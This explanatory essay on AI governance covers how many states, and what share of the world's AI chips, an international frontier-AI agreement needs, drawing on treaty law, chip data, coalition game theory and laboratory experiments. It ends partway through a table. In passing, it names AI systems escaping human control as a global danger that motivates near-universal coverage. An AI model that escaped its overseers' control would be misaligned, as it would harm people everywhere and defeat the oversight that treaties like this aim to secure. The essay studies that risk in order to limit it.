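# Minimum participation and compute coverage for an international agreement on frontier AI

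## What a participation threshold is and what it could count

An international agreement on frontier AI would oblige states to restrain or supervise the developers of the most capable AI systems. Some states would not accept those obligations, at least at first. A participation threshold is the level of acceptance the agreement needs. People use the phrase to mean either the number of ratifications needed to make the treaty legally binding or the share of the world's AI development that the rules must cover to be effective.

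How much participation is enough depends largely on what one counts. On 9 November 2026 six states signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed. Neither the United States nor China did. The six signatories are a small share of the world's governments, but coverage is much greater if one counts laboratories. *AI Chip Users* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the five American developers with the most computing power. A count of chipmaking would have to include the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the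 most advanced chip-printing machines.

### When a treaty starts and when it works

A treaty's entry-into-force rule specifies which ratifications make it binding. Most treaties require a certain number of states to ratify. Examples in the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties range from two states (a 1956 convention on slavery) to sixty (the statute of the International Criminal Court). Some treaties have a share rule, under which the ratifying states must account for a stated share of the regulated activity, as in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Others have a named-state rule, under which every state on a list must ratify, as in the nuclear test ban treaty. According to the handbook, negotiators add such conditions so that the states that matter most take part from the outset, and the conditions normally delay entry into force.

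An agreement's coverage is the share of some measured quantity that falls under it. The effectiveness threshold is the coverage at which the agreement achieves its purpose. Negotiators write the entry-into-force rule, but they can only estimate the effectiveness threshold, because it depends on what outsiders (states that have not accepted the obligations, and developers in those states) can do.

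The two can differ widely. Suppose ten states have all the world's AI chips. State A has 60%, State B has 24%, and eight small states have 2% each. They consider three treaties that set the same limits on AI training but take effect under different conditions.

| Starting rule | Who ratifies | In force? | Chips under the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any six states | The eight small states | Yes | 16% |
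| All ten states | Everyone except one small state | No | None in law; 98% if the nine comply anyway |
| States with 70% of the chips | A and the eight small states | Yes | 76% |

The six-state treaty is in force but useless, because A and B carry on as before. The ten-state treaty has no legal force, but if nine states write its limits into their own laws, those limits will cover nearly every chip in the world. Under the 70% rule, State A has a blocking share. It holds more than 30% of the total, so the treaty cannot start until A ratifies. State B does not have a blocking share, but it would if the rule rose to 80%. If the treaty starts at 76%, whether it works depends on what B can do with the remaining 24%, not on the starting rule.

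The UN climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calls a nuclear disarmament treaty meaningless if 180 non-nuclear states ratify it and no nuclear state does. Commodity agreements, by contrast, can require states that account for a large share of trade. To enter into force, the 2001 cocoa agreement needed exporters with 80% of listed exports and importers with 60% of listed imports. Of six successive cocoa agreements from 1972 on, five had not definitively entered into force when the United Nations compiled its handbook. Governments often put such agreements into effect provisionally among the states that are ready.

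### Limits on training runs

Writers on AI treaties also use "threshold" to mean a limit on the amount of computation in a single training run, the process that produces an AI model. They measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Proposals in the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) regulate AI whose training exceeds a set number of FLOP, and one draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. A limit can also apply to speed, measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days do as much arithmetic as 100,000 identical chips running for ten days, so a limit on total FLOP treats the two runs alike, while a limit on FLOP per second restricts the larger cluster more.

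A training-compute threshold sets what developers may not do, and a participation threshold concerns how many of them must obey, but the two interact. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and notes that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would let more actors break an agreement. Coverage of 95% might be enough while training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips but too little once it takes 5,000, even if no state has left the agreement.

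### Counting chips

Chips are easier to count than ideas or programming skill. Compute here means the processing capacity of specialised AI chips, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). One Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, cost about $34,000 on release. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. TSMC and ASML are bottleneck suppliers because chipmakers need their products and have no adequate substitute. The main exception is the Chinese firm Huawei, which uses a separate supply chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

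The resulting count is good but incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after further tracing, on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, so the count is too imprecise for a treaty that depends on a difference of two or three percentage points.

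Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder than finding the chips' owners. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips by facility, although it was looking just for large facilities. Facilities of about 10,000 H100s show up reliably in satellite images, but smaller ones often don't.

Chips differ widely in power, so a count needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from specifications on paper, and real performance can be very different. For example, a data summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which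 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A coalition (the states that have accepted an agreement's obligations) could therefore hold a different share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its H100-equivalents.

### Compute, chipmaking or laboratories

Installed compute is the most direct measure of what developers can do now. Negotiators could instead count chip production, measured in finished chips or in the components Epoch AI uses in its cost estimates: processor dies, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Or they could count frontier laboratories, the developers whose best models are no more than about a year behind the most capable in the world. There are so few of these laboratories that percentages would be a crude measure. If there were ten, each would count for ten percentage points. A laboratory's compute is also an imperfect guide to whether it belongs on the list, since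 Epoch AI regards the leading Chinese laboratories as globally competitive with fewer resources.

Compute is the stock of all working chips, and chipmaking is the flow that adds to it each year. The stock of most goods changes slowly, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at that pace and few chips retire, chips less than a year old make up 60% of its computing power, and chips less than two years old make up 84%.

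A coalition's share of the stock can fall quickly under those conditions. If it holds 90% of the stock but receives only 60% of new production, its share drops to 72% after one year and 65% after two. Conversely, a coalition that controls the factories can start with a modest share of the chips and soon have most of them. A treaty that measured only the compute installed on the day of signature would not account for these changes.

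### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

A Chinese developer could rent a data centre in Malaysia that an American cloud company operates. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally let Chinese customers use cloud compute outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. If Malaysia and the United States join an agreement and China does not, is that data centre covered?

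International law supports more than one answer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two main principles. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, which here means Malaysia. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own people and companies abroad, which brings in the United States through the operator and arguably China through the tenant. Of the 775 existing and planned data-centre projects the team compiled outside the United States, American companies operated 18%, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. These figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024, the team could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and Chinese projects are probably under-reported. A state with a legal claim may also lack control, which depends on whether the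 company cooperates and whether the government can enforce its orders.

Published shares of "AI compute" differ in the same way. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate by location, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also includes an estimate by ownership, that five American companies own 71% of the world's compute. Neither estimate measures who uses the compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind has no access to a large portion of the chips Google owns. Location matters most to an inspector and ownership to a court, but the user decides what to train. A rule based on shares of compute has to specify whether it counts by location, ownership or use, or two states will both claim the same chips.

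### When a percentage is a sensible target

In an additive problem, the harm depends on the sum of what everyone does. If a hundred households in a valley heat with equally smoky wood stoves and eighty switch to electricity, 80% of the smoke disappears. In a weakest-link problem, a single actor can undo everyone's protection. If an apartment building has one street door, eighty careful tenants achieve nothing when another props it open. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) introduced the distinction in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, using the example of a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Mathematically, everyone's protection is the sum of the individual efforts in the additive case and the smallest of them in the weakest-link case.

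Hirshleifer also showed that people neglect the common good less under the weakest-link rule, because each contributor can see that their own lapse would make the whole effort fail. This is reassuring only if everyone wants the effort to succeed. A state that hopes to gain from building a dangerous system might break the agreement deliberately, even knowing that this would make it fail.

Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. Fraud and routine cybercrime probably grow with the amount of poorly supervised AI in use, so any increase in coverage does some good. But an AI system that escapes human control could hurt people everywhere, whichever state it came from. For dangers of this sort, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a paper on networks of interacting AI agents, states that compliance by the major actors is not sufficient.

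A participation target below 100% can still be useful, because a state with no chips cannot run a frontier project. What matters is how much compute a single outsider, or a group of outsiders working together, can gather for one project. A percentage describes this poorly. Suppose an agreement covers 90% of a stock of 20 million H100-class chips. The remaining two million are enough for many frontier projects if one state holds them. If they are spread evenly over fifty states, each has 40,000, which is still within the range Epoch AI gives for a frontier project. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, the uncovered 10% grows from two million chips to five million. A fixed percentage therefore gets looser every year, unless the compute that a dangerous system requires rises as fast.

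### What the agreement is for

Common safety standards need the least coverage. The Paris Call (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) refers to laying the foundations for safe adoption. A developer that tests its models properly makes them safer for its own customers whatever its rivals do, so an agreement on standards starts to be useful with its first few members.

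A slowdown has to bind the leaders and everyone close enough behind to overtake them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough judgements from late 2025, by advocates of a halt at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but they illustrate how partial coverage can gain time. Whether two years is enough depends on what the coalition wants to do in that time.

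A ban on superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at every mental task, is the most demanding aim. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", so on their view the effectiveness threshold is close to 100% of the world's capable developers. They think the treaty could start with a much smaller group of states, provided it includes the United States and China. They expect a coalition led by these two to draw in nearly all other states by offering access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions, and to suppress dangerous development in any that refuse.

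## Economic models of when states join an agreement and stay in it

Scher and colleagues expect other states to follow a US–Chinese core into an agreement. Each state's decision would depend on what it could gain by joining and by staying out. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1990s, mostly for treaties on pollution. They start from the fact that no court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or remain in it, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

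### The standard model

The model has two stages. In the first, each state decides whether to join. In the second, members choose the actions that maximize their combined benefit, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

*Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) gives the two conditions for a stable coalition. A coalition of n states has internal stability if each member does at least as well as it would by leaving while the other n − 1 stay in. It has external stability if each outsider does better outside than it would by joining as member n + 1. Economists first used these conditions in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). Cartels have a similar problem, because a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without cutting its own output.

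Suppose ten equal states are considering an agreement to restrain their AI developers. Each state that restrains its developers loses 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A state that does this alone has a net loss of 2.5, so without an agreement no state restrains its developers and every state gets zero.

| States that comply | Each of them gets | Each other state gets | World total |
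| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A coalition of four is the smallest that benefits its members, and it is stable. If one member leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets zero instead of 0.5. A coalition of five is unstable because the other four continue if one member leaves, and that member gets 4 instead of 1.5. Every larger coalition is unstable for the same reason. A state that leaves saves 3.5 and gives up only 1, unless its departure makes the others stop.

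The model predicts that four of the ten states will join and that the agreement will achieve 40% of the possible gain. Nearly all of that gain, 24 out of 26, goes to the six outsiders. Each state would rather stay out, and the model does not determine which four join.

### Why large coalitions form when there is little to gain

Changing the cost of restraint changes the size of the stable coalition, but in a discouraging direction.

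| Cost of complying | Stable coalition | World gain with that coalition | World gain if all ten comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

When states give up little by restraining themselves, two are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the other eight can leave it to them. When they give up a lot, nine have to take part before anyone benefits, and there is then little benefit to share. Barrett gives a related reason in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. Large gains from cooperation often come with large gains from free riding, which only stiff penalties can deter, and states are often unwilling to carry them out.

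In the ten-state example, a state either complies or does not, but the founding models let states choose how much to do. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) and a 1993 paper by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco found that only a few states join such agreements without further incentives. Grabisch and colleagues put the typical number at two or three.

Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through a case with ten identical countries. Each country's benefit rises in proportion to the world's total pollution cuts, and its cost rises with the square of its own cut. Members cut more as their number grows, because each takes account of the benefit to all the others. With two members, each member earns 4,000 and each outsider earns 4,600. A third country would also earn 4,600 as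 a member, so it loses nothing by joining. A fourth would earn 5,600 as a member but 6,200 outside, so the coalition stops at three. The world's net benefit is then 57,200, compared with 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation, so the treaty secures about 12% of the available gain.

The result that three countries sign depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves. Barrett reports other versions of the model in which no countries sign, or two, or any number up to all of them. He regards as robust the conclusion that when there are many countries, a self-enforcing agreement can do little better than no agreement.

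Finus models a coalition whose members each do only a fraction of what would be best for the coalition, which weakens their incentive to leave. In Barrett's ten-country case, if members did half of what would be best for the coalition, six countries would sign instead of three. Each of the six would cut as much as each of the three did, and the world's net benefit would rise to 76,400. An AI agreement that required less than its keenest members wanted might likewise achieve more, provided that partial restraint has some benefit.

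Foresight can also enlarge a coalition. In the standard model, a state thinking of leaving expects the other members to stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2006 model by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis in which the state also considers who would leave next. In the ten-state example, this makes a coalition of eight stable. If one member left, others would follow until only four remained, and the first to leave would get 4 instead of the 4.5 it got as a member. A coalition of all ten is still unstable, because departures would stop at eight members, and a state outside a coalition of eight gets 8.

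### A clause that requires everyone

Now suppose the ten states write a treaty that takes effect only if all ten ratify it. If nine have ratified, the tenth chooses between a payoff of 6.5 (everyone complies) and zero (nobody does). It can no longer race ahead while the others hold back. Because the clause makes every state's ratification decisive, all ten ratify.

The clause also protects a state that ratifies early. That state does not have to comply until the others have ratified too, so it does not risk being one of only three states that comply at a loss. This protection is useful even when no state wants to free ride.

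If one state refuses to ratify, then under the clause the treaty does not take effect and the other nine get zero. But if they go ahead without the tenth, they get 5.5 each. They could sign a new treaty with a lower minimum, apply the old one provisionally or write its limits into their own laws. A state that expects them to do this will refuse to ratify, since it gets 9 outside and only 6.5 inside. The threat to abandon the treaty is believable only if the nine would give up 5.5 each to carry it out.

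The same reasoning applies to any minimum from five to nine. A minimum of four is believable, because three states would be better off giving up on the agreement. In this simple example, the only believable clause requires as many states as would have joined anyway.

The clause is stronger when it is harder to start again. If a new conference and a new round of ratifications would cost each of the nine more than 5.5, they would abandon the treaty. Delay could have the same effect. If most of the benefit of restraining AI developers comes in the next two years and a replacement treaty takes two years to negotiate, the first treaty is close to a last chance, and a holdout has to take the clause seriously. If the nine could instead impose the limits at home within a week, they would lose little to delay, so their threat to abandon the treaty would be weak.

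In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (working paper 2003, journal article 2009), Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice let the states choose the minimum themselves. Their game adds a first stage, in which the states set the number of members the treaty needs to take effect. The states then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The outcome is a partial coalition that depends on the minimum to hold it together.

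This explains why states agree to minimum participation clauses even when they don't intend to sign. In the ten-state example, raising the minimum from four to seven improves each member's result from 0.5 to 3.5 and each outsider's from 4 to 7. Exactly seven states join, because the agreement fails if any of them stays out, while joining would lower an eighth state's result from 7 to 4.5. All ten states prefer the higher minimum, including the three that plan to stay out. However, the game assumes that the minimum is credible, because it has no later stage in which six signatories could start again without the seventh.

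Minimum participation rules may also be useful for agreements among companies. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, study environmental agreements among firms in markets with few sellers. They find that when signatories benefit more than non-signatories, an agreement can form only with guaranteed minimum participation. Frontier AI is also a market with few sellers, so a laboratory that would accept safety rules alongside its competitors might still refuse to adopt them first.

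### Rivalry between members and outsiders

A state that stays out of a pollution treaty benefits from the members' emission cuts but does not usually try to overtake the members. AI developers compete for customers and states compete for military advantage, so a state that slows its AI development may fall behind one that does not.

Suppose each member loses 0.3 for every state that keeps racing. With four members, six states keep racing, so each member loses 1.8, which turns its gain of 0.5 into a net loss of 1.3. With five members, each breaks even. With six members, four states still race and each member gets 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, so the smallest worthwhile coalition rises from four to six.

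Rivalry makes the agreement harder to start, since six states have to commit instead of four, but it also makes the stable coalition larger. If one of the six leaves, the other five gain nothing by continuing, so the agreement depends on all six staying. The world's total gain rises from 26 to 31.8.

The minimum rises further as the loss from each racing state grows. If each racing state causes each member a loss of 1, the coalition needs seven members, and if the loss is 3, it needs nine. Above 5.5 it needs all ten, because a single racing state then does more harm than nine members gain from one another's restraint. A clause requiring all ten to join is then fully credible, because the other nine would abandon the agreement if one stayed out. But any one state can prevent the agreement, as in a weakest-link problem.

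The design of an AI agreement therefore depends heavily on how strong the rivalry is. If it is weak, a minority of states can usefully begin without the rest, so they would not really hold out for universal participation. If it is so strong that members cannot tolerate one serious outsider, they would hold out, and the agreement is fragile because one such state can end it by staying out.

### States of different sizes

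Suppose one state in the ten-state example with rivalry is a giant whose racing lowers each member's payoff by 3 instead of 0.3. A coalition that includes the giant still needs six members, while one without it needs eight. If the giant's racing lowers each member's payoff by more than 5.5, even a coalition of all nine other states cannot profitably proceed without it. The giant then has to join if it wants any agreement, so it cannot free-ride on the others.

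Barrett notes that differences between countries make it easier to see how an agreement could form, since those with the most to gain can go first. They also allow more than one stable outcome. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, model an agreement among twelve states or groups of states to remove old satellites from orbit. The participants differ in how many satellites they launch. Those that launch more gain more from a cleaner orbit and can remove a given number of satellites more cheaply. In this model, 1,280 of the 4,096 possible coalitions are stable.

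The stable coalition that removes the most satellites consists of the three largest launchers and the three smallest. These six account for about 66% of launches and achieve 46% of the removals that all twelve would make under full cooperation. The coalition relies on payments between members that leave each better off inside than outside. The costs and the list of states are rough assumptions, but the example shows how far a coalition's share of an activity can differ from the share of the benefit it secures.

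A large coalition can still be ineffective. Grabisch and colleagues summarise 2013 work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little damage from it. Those countries contribute little, so including them does not reduce pollution much.

A coalition can also shrink as the danger grows. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) simulates unequal regions that can join or leave a climate coalition at any time. The advanced regions form its core, and emerging and developing regions do most of the joining and leaving. As the planet warms, the gap between members' and outsiders' emissions widens, so staying outside becomes more attractive and the coalition shrinks. The threat of an abrupt, irreversible change in the climate leads regions to cut emissions as a precaution, but it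 also shrinks the coalition further by making it more tempting to rely on everyone else's cuts.

This is a warning for any plan to recruit more members once the risks of AI are obvious. If the agreement tightens its limits as AI becomes more dangerous, an outsider's advantage over the members would grow. Fear of the danger could still outweigh that advantage, particularly in a state that thinks its own restraint is decisive.

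### Penalties, club benefits and tipping

Members can also make staying out less attractive. Carraro (2005), in *Advances in Negotiation Theory*, summarises Barrett's proposal from the mid-1990s to link environmental protection to trade liberalisation, so that the threat of trade sanctions deters free riders. William Nordhaus's 2015 proposal for a climate club would similarly have members charge a tariff on imports from non-members.

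If each member in the ten-state example without rivalry imposes a trade penalty that costs each outsider 0.5, an outsider's best choice depends on how many states have already joined. With four members, an outsider gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had without the penalties. Joining would give it 1.5, so it stays out. With five members, it gets 2.5 either way. With six, it gets 3 by staying out and 3.5 by joining, so it joins. Each new member increases the total penalty on the remaining outsiders, so they join too. Once all ten are members, a state that left would get 4.5 instead of 6.5.

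There are now two stable outcomes, four members and ten, and six is the tipping point between them. Barrett compares joining such a treaty to a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most others do. A minimum participation clause is more useful combined with penalties than on its own. A treaty that starts with six members is already at the tipping point, and the penalties then keep states in without any threat to abandon the agreement.

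The tipping point depends on the penalty. If each member's penalty reduces an outsider's payoff by only 0.25, the last holdout loses 2.25 when all nine others impose it, which is less than the 2.5 it saves by staying out, so there is no tipping point. If the penalty is 1, the first four members are enough to bring in everyone else. When states are unequal, the tipping point depends on how much trade the members control. A small coalition that makes a product everyone needs could put more pressure on outsiders to join than a large one that does not.

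In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) points out that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, partly because trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. He adds that other states may regard a very heavy penalty as illegitimate, particularly if it enforces an unfair agreement, and may respond with a trade war.

A trade dispute from 2002 shows when a threat works. The United States put tariffs on steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett explains that the rules gave the European Union a reason to carry out its threat and the United States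 a reason to yield. Trade agreements are easier to enforce this way than climate agreements because trade takes place between pairs of countries, whereas every country shares the benefit of a safer climate.

Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members and undermine their own efforts. A threat to withhold AI chips could be credible for a similar reason. If refusing to sell to an outsider costs a member 0.2 in lost business but slows the outsider enough to spare the member the 0.3 loss from rivalry, the member is better off refusing. A tariff on the outsider's wine or furniture would not slow it in this way, so members would be tempted to drop the tariff.

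Club benefits encourage participation by making membership more valuable. Cai and colleagues compare them with sanctions. In their model, members share technology and lower tariffs for one another, and the benefit grows with the coalition's share of the world economy. Benefits and sanctions sustain coalitions of similar size, but benefits leave the regions better off overall, while sanctions cut emissions more. Keeping every region in the coalition requires a higher sanction rate than benefit rate. For an AI agreement, the benefit could be access to chips or advanced models.

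Bundling has limits, though. Finus doubts that governments would exclude a country from a trade agreement or defence pact merely because it had not signed an environmental treaty. Most of the linked deals he knows of involve only two countries. Carraro also describes a trade-off between size and scope, because a coalition that cooperates on too many issues may attract few members.

A charge for leaving could help an agreement keep its members. Grabisch and colleagues simulate countries joining and leaving one at a time and find that an exit cost can lead to a larger stable coalition. In the ten-state example, without rivalry or trade penalties, a member of any coalition larger than four gains 2.5 by leaving. An exit cost above 2.5 would therefore keep all ten in the agreement once they had joined. It would give them no reason to join, and a state unsure about the agreement might stay out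 to avoid the risk of having to pay.

### Models of AI agreements

In *Part III* of a report on chips with built-in compliance checks, Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse an agreement between two rival blocs. Each bloc can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one bloc discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and they race.

Suppose each side values keeping to the agreement at 1, winning the race at V, and either losing the race or a catastrophe that ruins both sides at zero. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first to cheat wins with probability w when there is no catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is V × (1 − d) × w. The agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

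Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10%. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, the agreement holds if the first cheater would have less than a 74% chance of winning. If inspectors detect violations quickly, the cheater has little head start and its chance of winning stays near 50%. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

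The same calculation applies to a state deciding whether to join, and a leader's decision depends heavily on how dangerous it believes the race to be. At these values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would decline, because racing is worth 1.08 to it. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more.

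The model probably understates how attractive cheating is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than to AI systems that have escaped control. If losing to human rivals were worth 0.5 instead of zero, the limit would drop from 74% to 61%.

The model also has no outsiders, so it cannot show how much coverage two blocs need. Poor coverage can weaken an agreement by giving its members a stronger reason to cheat. Suppose a third developer had a 20% chance of overtaking both blocs if they held back, which would leave them with nothing, and no chance if they raced. Keeping to the agreement would then be worth 0.8, and the limit would be 59%.

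A model posted to an online forum in 2026 produces a coverage threshold. A developer gets zero if it stays outside the agreement. If it joins, it receives a benefit of 0.80 times coverage, the share of frontier AI capacity that is both inside the agreement and credibly verified. Following the rules reduces its payoff by 0.20, and a 6% chance of a mistaken fine of 1.46 adds an expected loss of about 0.09. Developers join once coverage passes 0.36, because the benefit then exceeds these losses.

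The author, who has no formal training in game theory, invented the inputs as illustrations. The 36% figure is therefore not an estimate, and halving the benefit of membership would double it to 72%.

The model's implications for fines are more useful. With 60% coverage and a 50% chance of detecting cheating, a fine below 1.02 fails to deter secret cheating, while a fine above 4.67 makes even honest developers stay out. Better detection deters cheating without driving honest developers away.

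The model's most consequential assumption is that a state that stays outside gets a payoff of zero at every level of coverage. This leaves out the free riding that keeps coalitions small in the standard model. If an outsider gained 0.5 times coverage because its competitors had slowed down, the threshold would rise from 36% to 96%.

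## Laboratory experiments on minimum participation rules

The standard model of coalitions assumes that states care only about their own payoffs. Economists have tested similar models in experiments where people, mostly students, play for money. In a typical experiment, each player receives some points and can keep them or give them to a common fund. Every point in the fund pays a return to everyone in the group, including players who gave nothing. The group earns most if everyone gives, but each player earns more by keeping their points. The experimenter then lets players form a coalition whose members must give.

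### Profitable coalitions that players turn down

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had groups of four play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each player started each round with 20 points, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four players. Players first said whether they were willing to join a coalition whose members had to contribute all 20 points. The volunteers then learned how many others had volunteered, and the coalition formed only if every volunteer confirmed. Its members gave up 2 points in total to form it.

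If no coalition forms and nobody contributes, each player earns 20 points. In a coalition of three, each member earns 23.3, while an outsider who contributes nothing earns 44. In a coalition of all four players, each earns 31.5. Players who cared only about points would accept a coalition of three, but groups with three volunteers formed one only 23% of the time. Groups with four volunteers formed a coalition 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. Coalitions formed in 43% of rounds, and 83% of those coalitions included all four players. Contributions averaged 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in groups that could not form coalitions.

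In a second version, each point contributed returned 0.65 points to everyone, so even a coalition of two was profitable. Coalitions formed in 60% of rounds, and 68% of those coalitions included everyone. When exactly three people volunteered, they still turned down the coalition more often than not. Contributions averaged 14.1 points, compared with 12.4 without coalitions, but the difference could be due to chance.

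Kosfeld and colleagues think players refused because they disliked the inequality between members and free riders. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, point out that players in that experiment volunteered before the coalition had decided whether to act, so they did not know what they would earn by volunteering. This uncertainty might also explain why the coalitions were so large.

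McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, used a procedure closer to treaty-making. In each of 20 rounds, groups of six voted on the minimum number of members a coalition needed, and the number with the most votes became the rule. Players then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had already joined or refused. If no coalition formed, a player who contributed nothing earned 10 points. Each contribution took 10 points from the giver and returned 4.5 to everyone in the group (in half the groups, 5 to some players and 4 to others).

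In six of the twelve groups, every contribution was useful, so the efficient minimum was six. Players chose that minimum in 72% of rounds, and the coalition then formed 95% of the time. Across all minimums, coalitions formed in 85% of rounds, players made 4.8 of the six possible contributions on average, and groups secured about 80% of the possible gain.

In the other six groups, contributions beyond the third were worthless, so the efficient minimum was three. With equal returns, a coalition of three gives each member 13.5 points and each outsider 23.5, while a coalition of six gives everyone 13.5. Requiring all six to join makes no member better off and leaves each of the three who would have stayed out with 10 points less. Players still chose a minimum of six in 26% of rounds. They chose three in 49%, but the coalition then formed less than half the time. In 18 of the 31 failures, the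 player who blocked the coalition had voted for a minimum of three. Coalitions of some size formed in 47.5% of rounds, and groups secured only about a third of the possible gain.

People in these experiments usually choose the efficient minimum if it includes everyone. If it leaves free riders outside, they often choose an inefficient minimum or block a coalition that would have benefited its members. McEvoy and Stranlund also found that profitable coalitions form less often as the gap between members' and outsiders' payoffs widens. A coalition with 90% of the world's compute might be large enough to benefit all its members, yet fail because one of them refuses to restrain itself while a rival outside the coalition remains unrestrained.

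Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, compared fixed rules in groups of four, where each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player. For every 10 points a player starts with, each member of a coalition of three earns 12 and the outsider earns 22, while everyone in a coalition of four earns 16. A substantial proportion of groups tolerated a free rider and formed coalitions of three when the rule allowed it. But a minimum of three did not produce more coalitions than a minimum of four, and it produced lower total earnings.

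The third rule required four members at first and, if that attempt failed, only three at a second attempt. In theory, the fallback should encourage players to hold out because they expect the others to go ahead without them, just as a minimum participation clause loses its force if states would start again without the holdout. But players earned more in total than when three members were enough from the start. An AI treaty could similarly seek to include every major state first and fall back on a smaller agreement if that fails.

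### More players, more vetoes

Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), repeated the 2009 experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the returns so that a coalition containing a given fraction of the group was equally profitable at every group size, and half the group was always enough to profit. The groups of four behaved much as in the 2009 experiment, but the larger groups almost never formed coalitions.

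| Experiment | Group size | Rounds with a coalition | Average share of group inside | Contributions, as share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosfeld and colleagues, return 0.4 | 4 | 43% | 96% | 53% |
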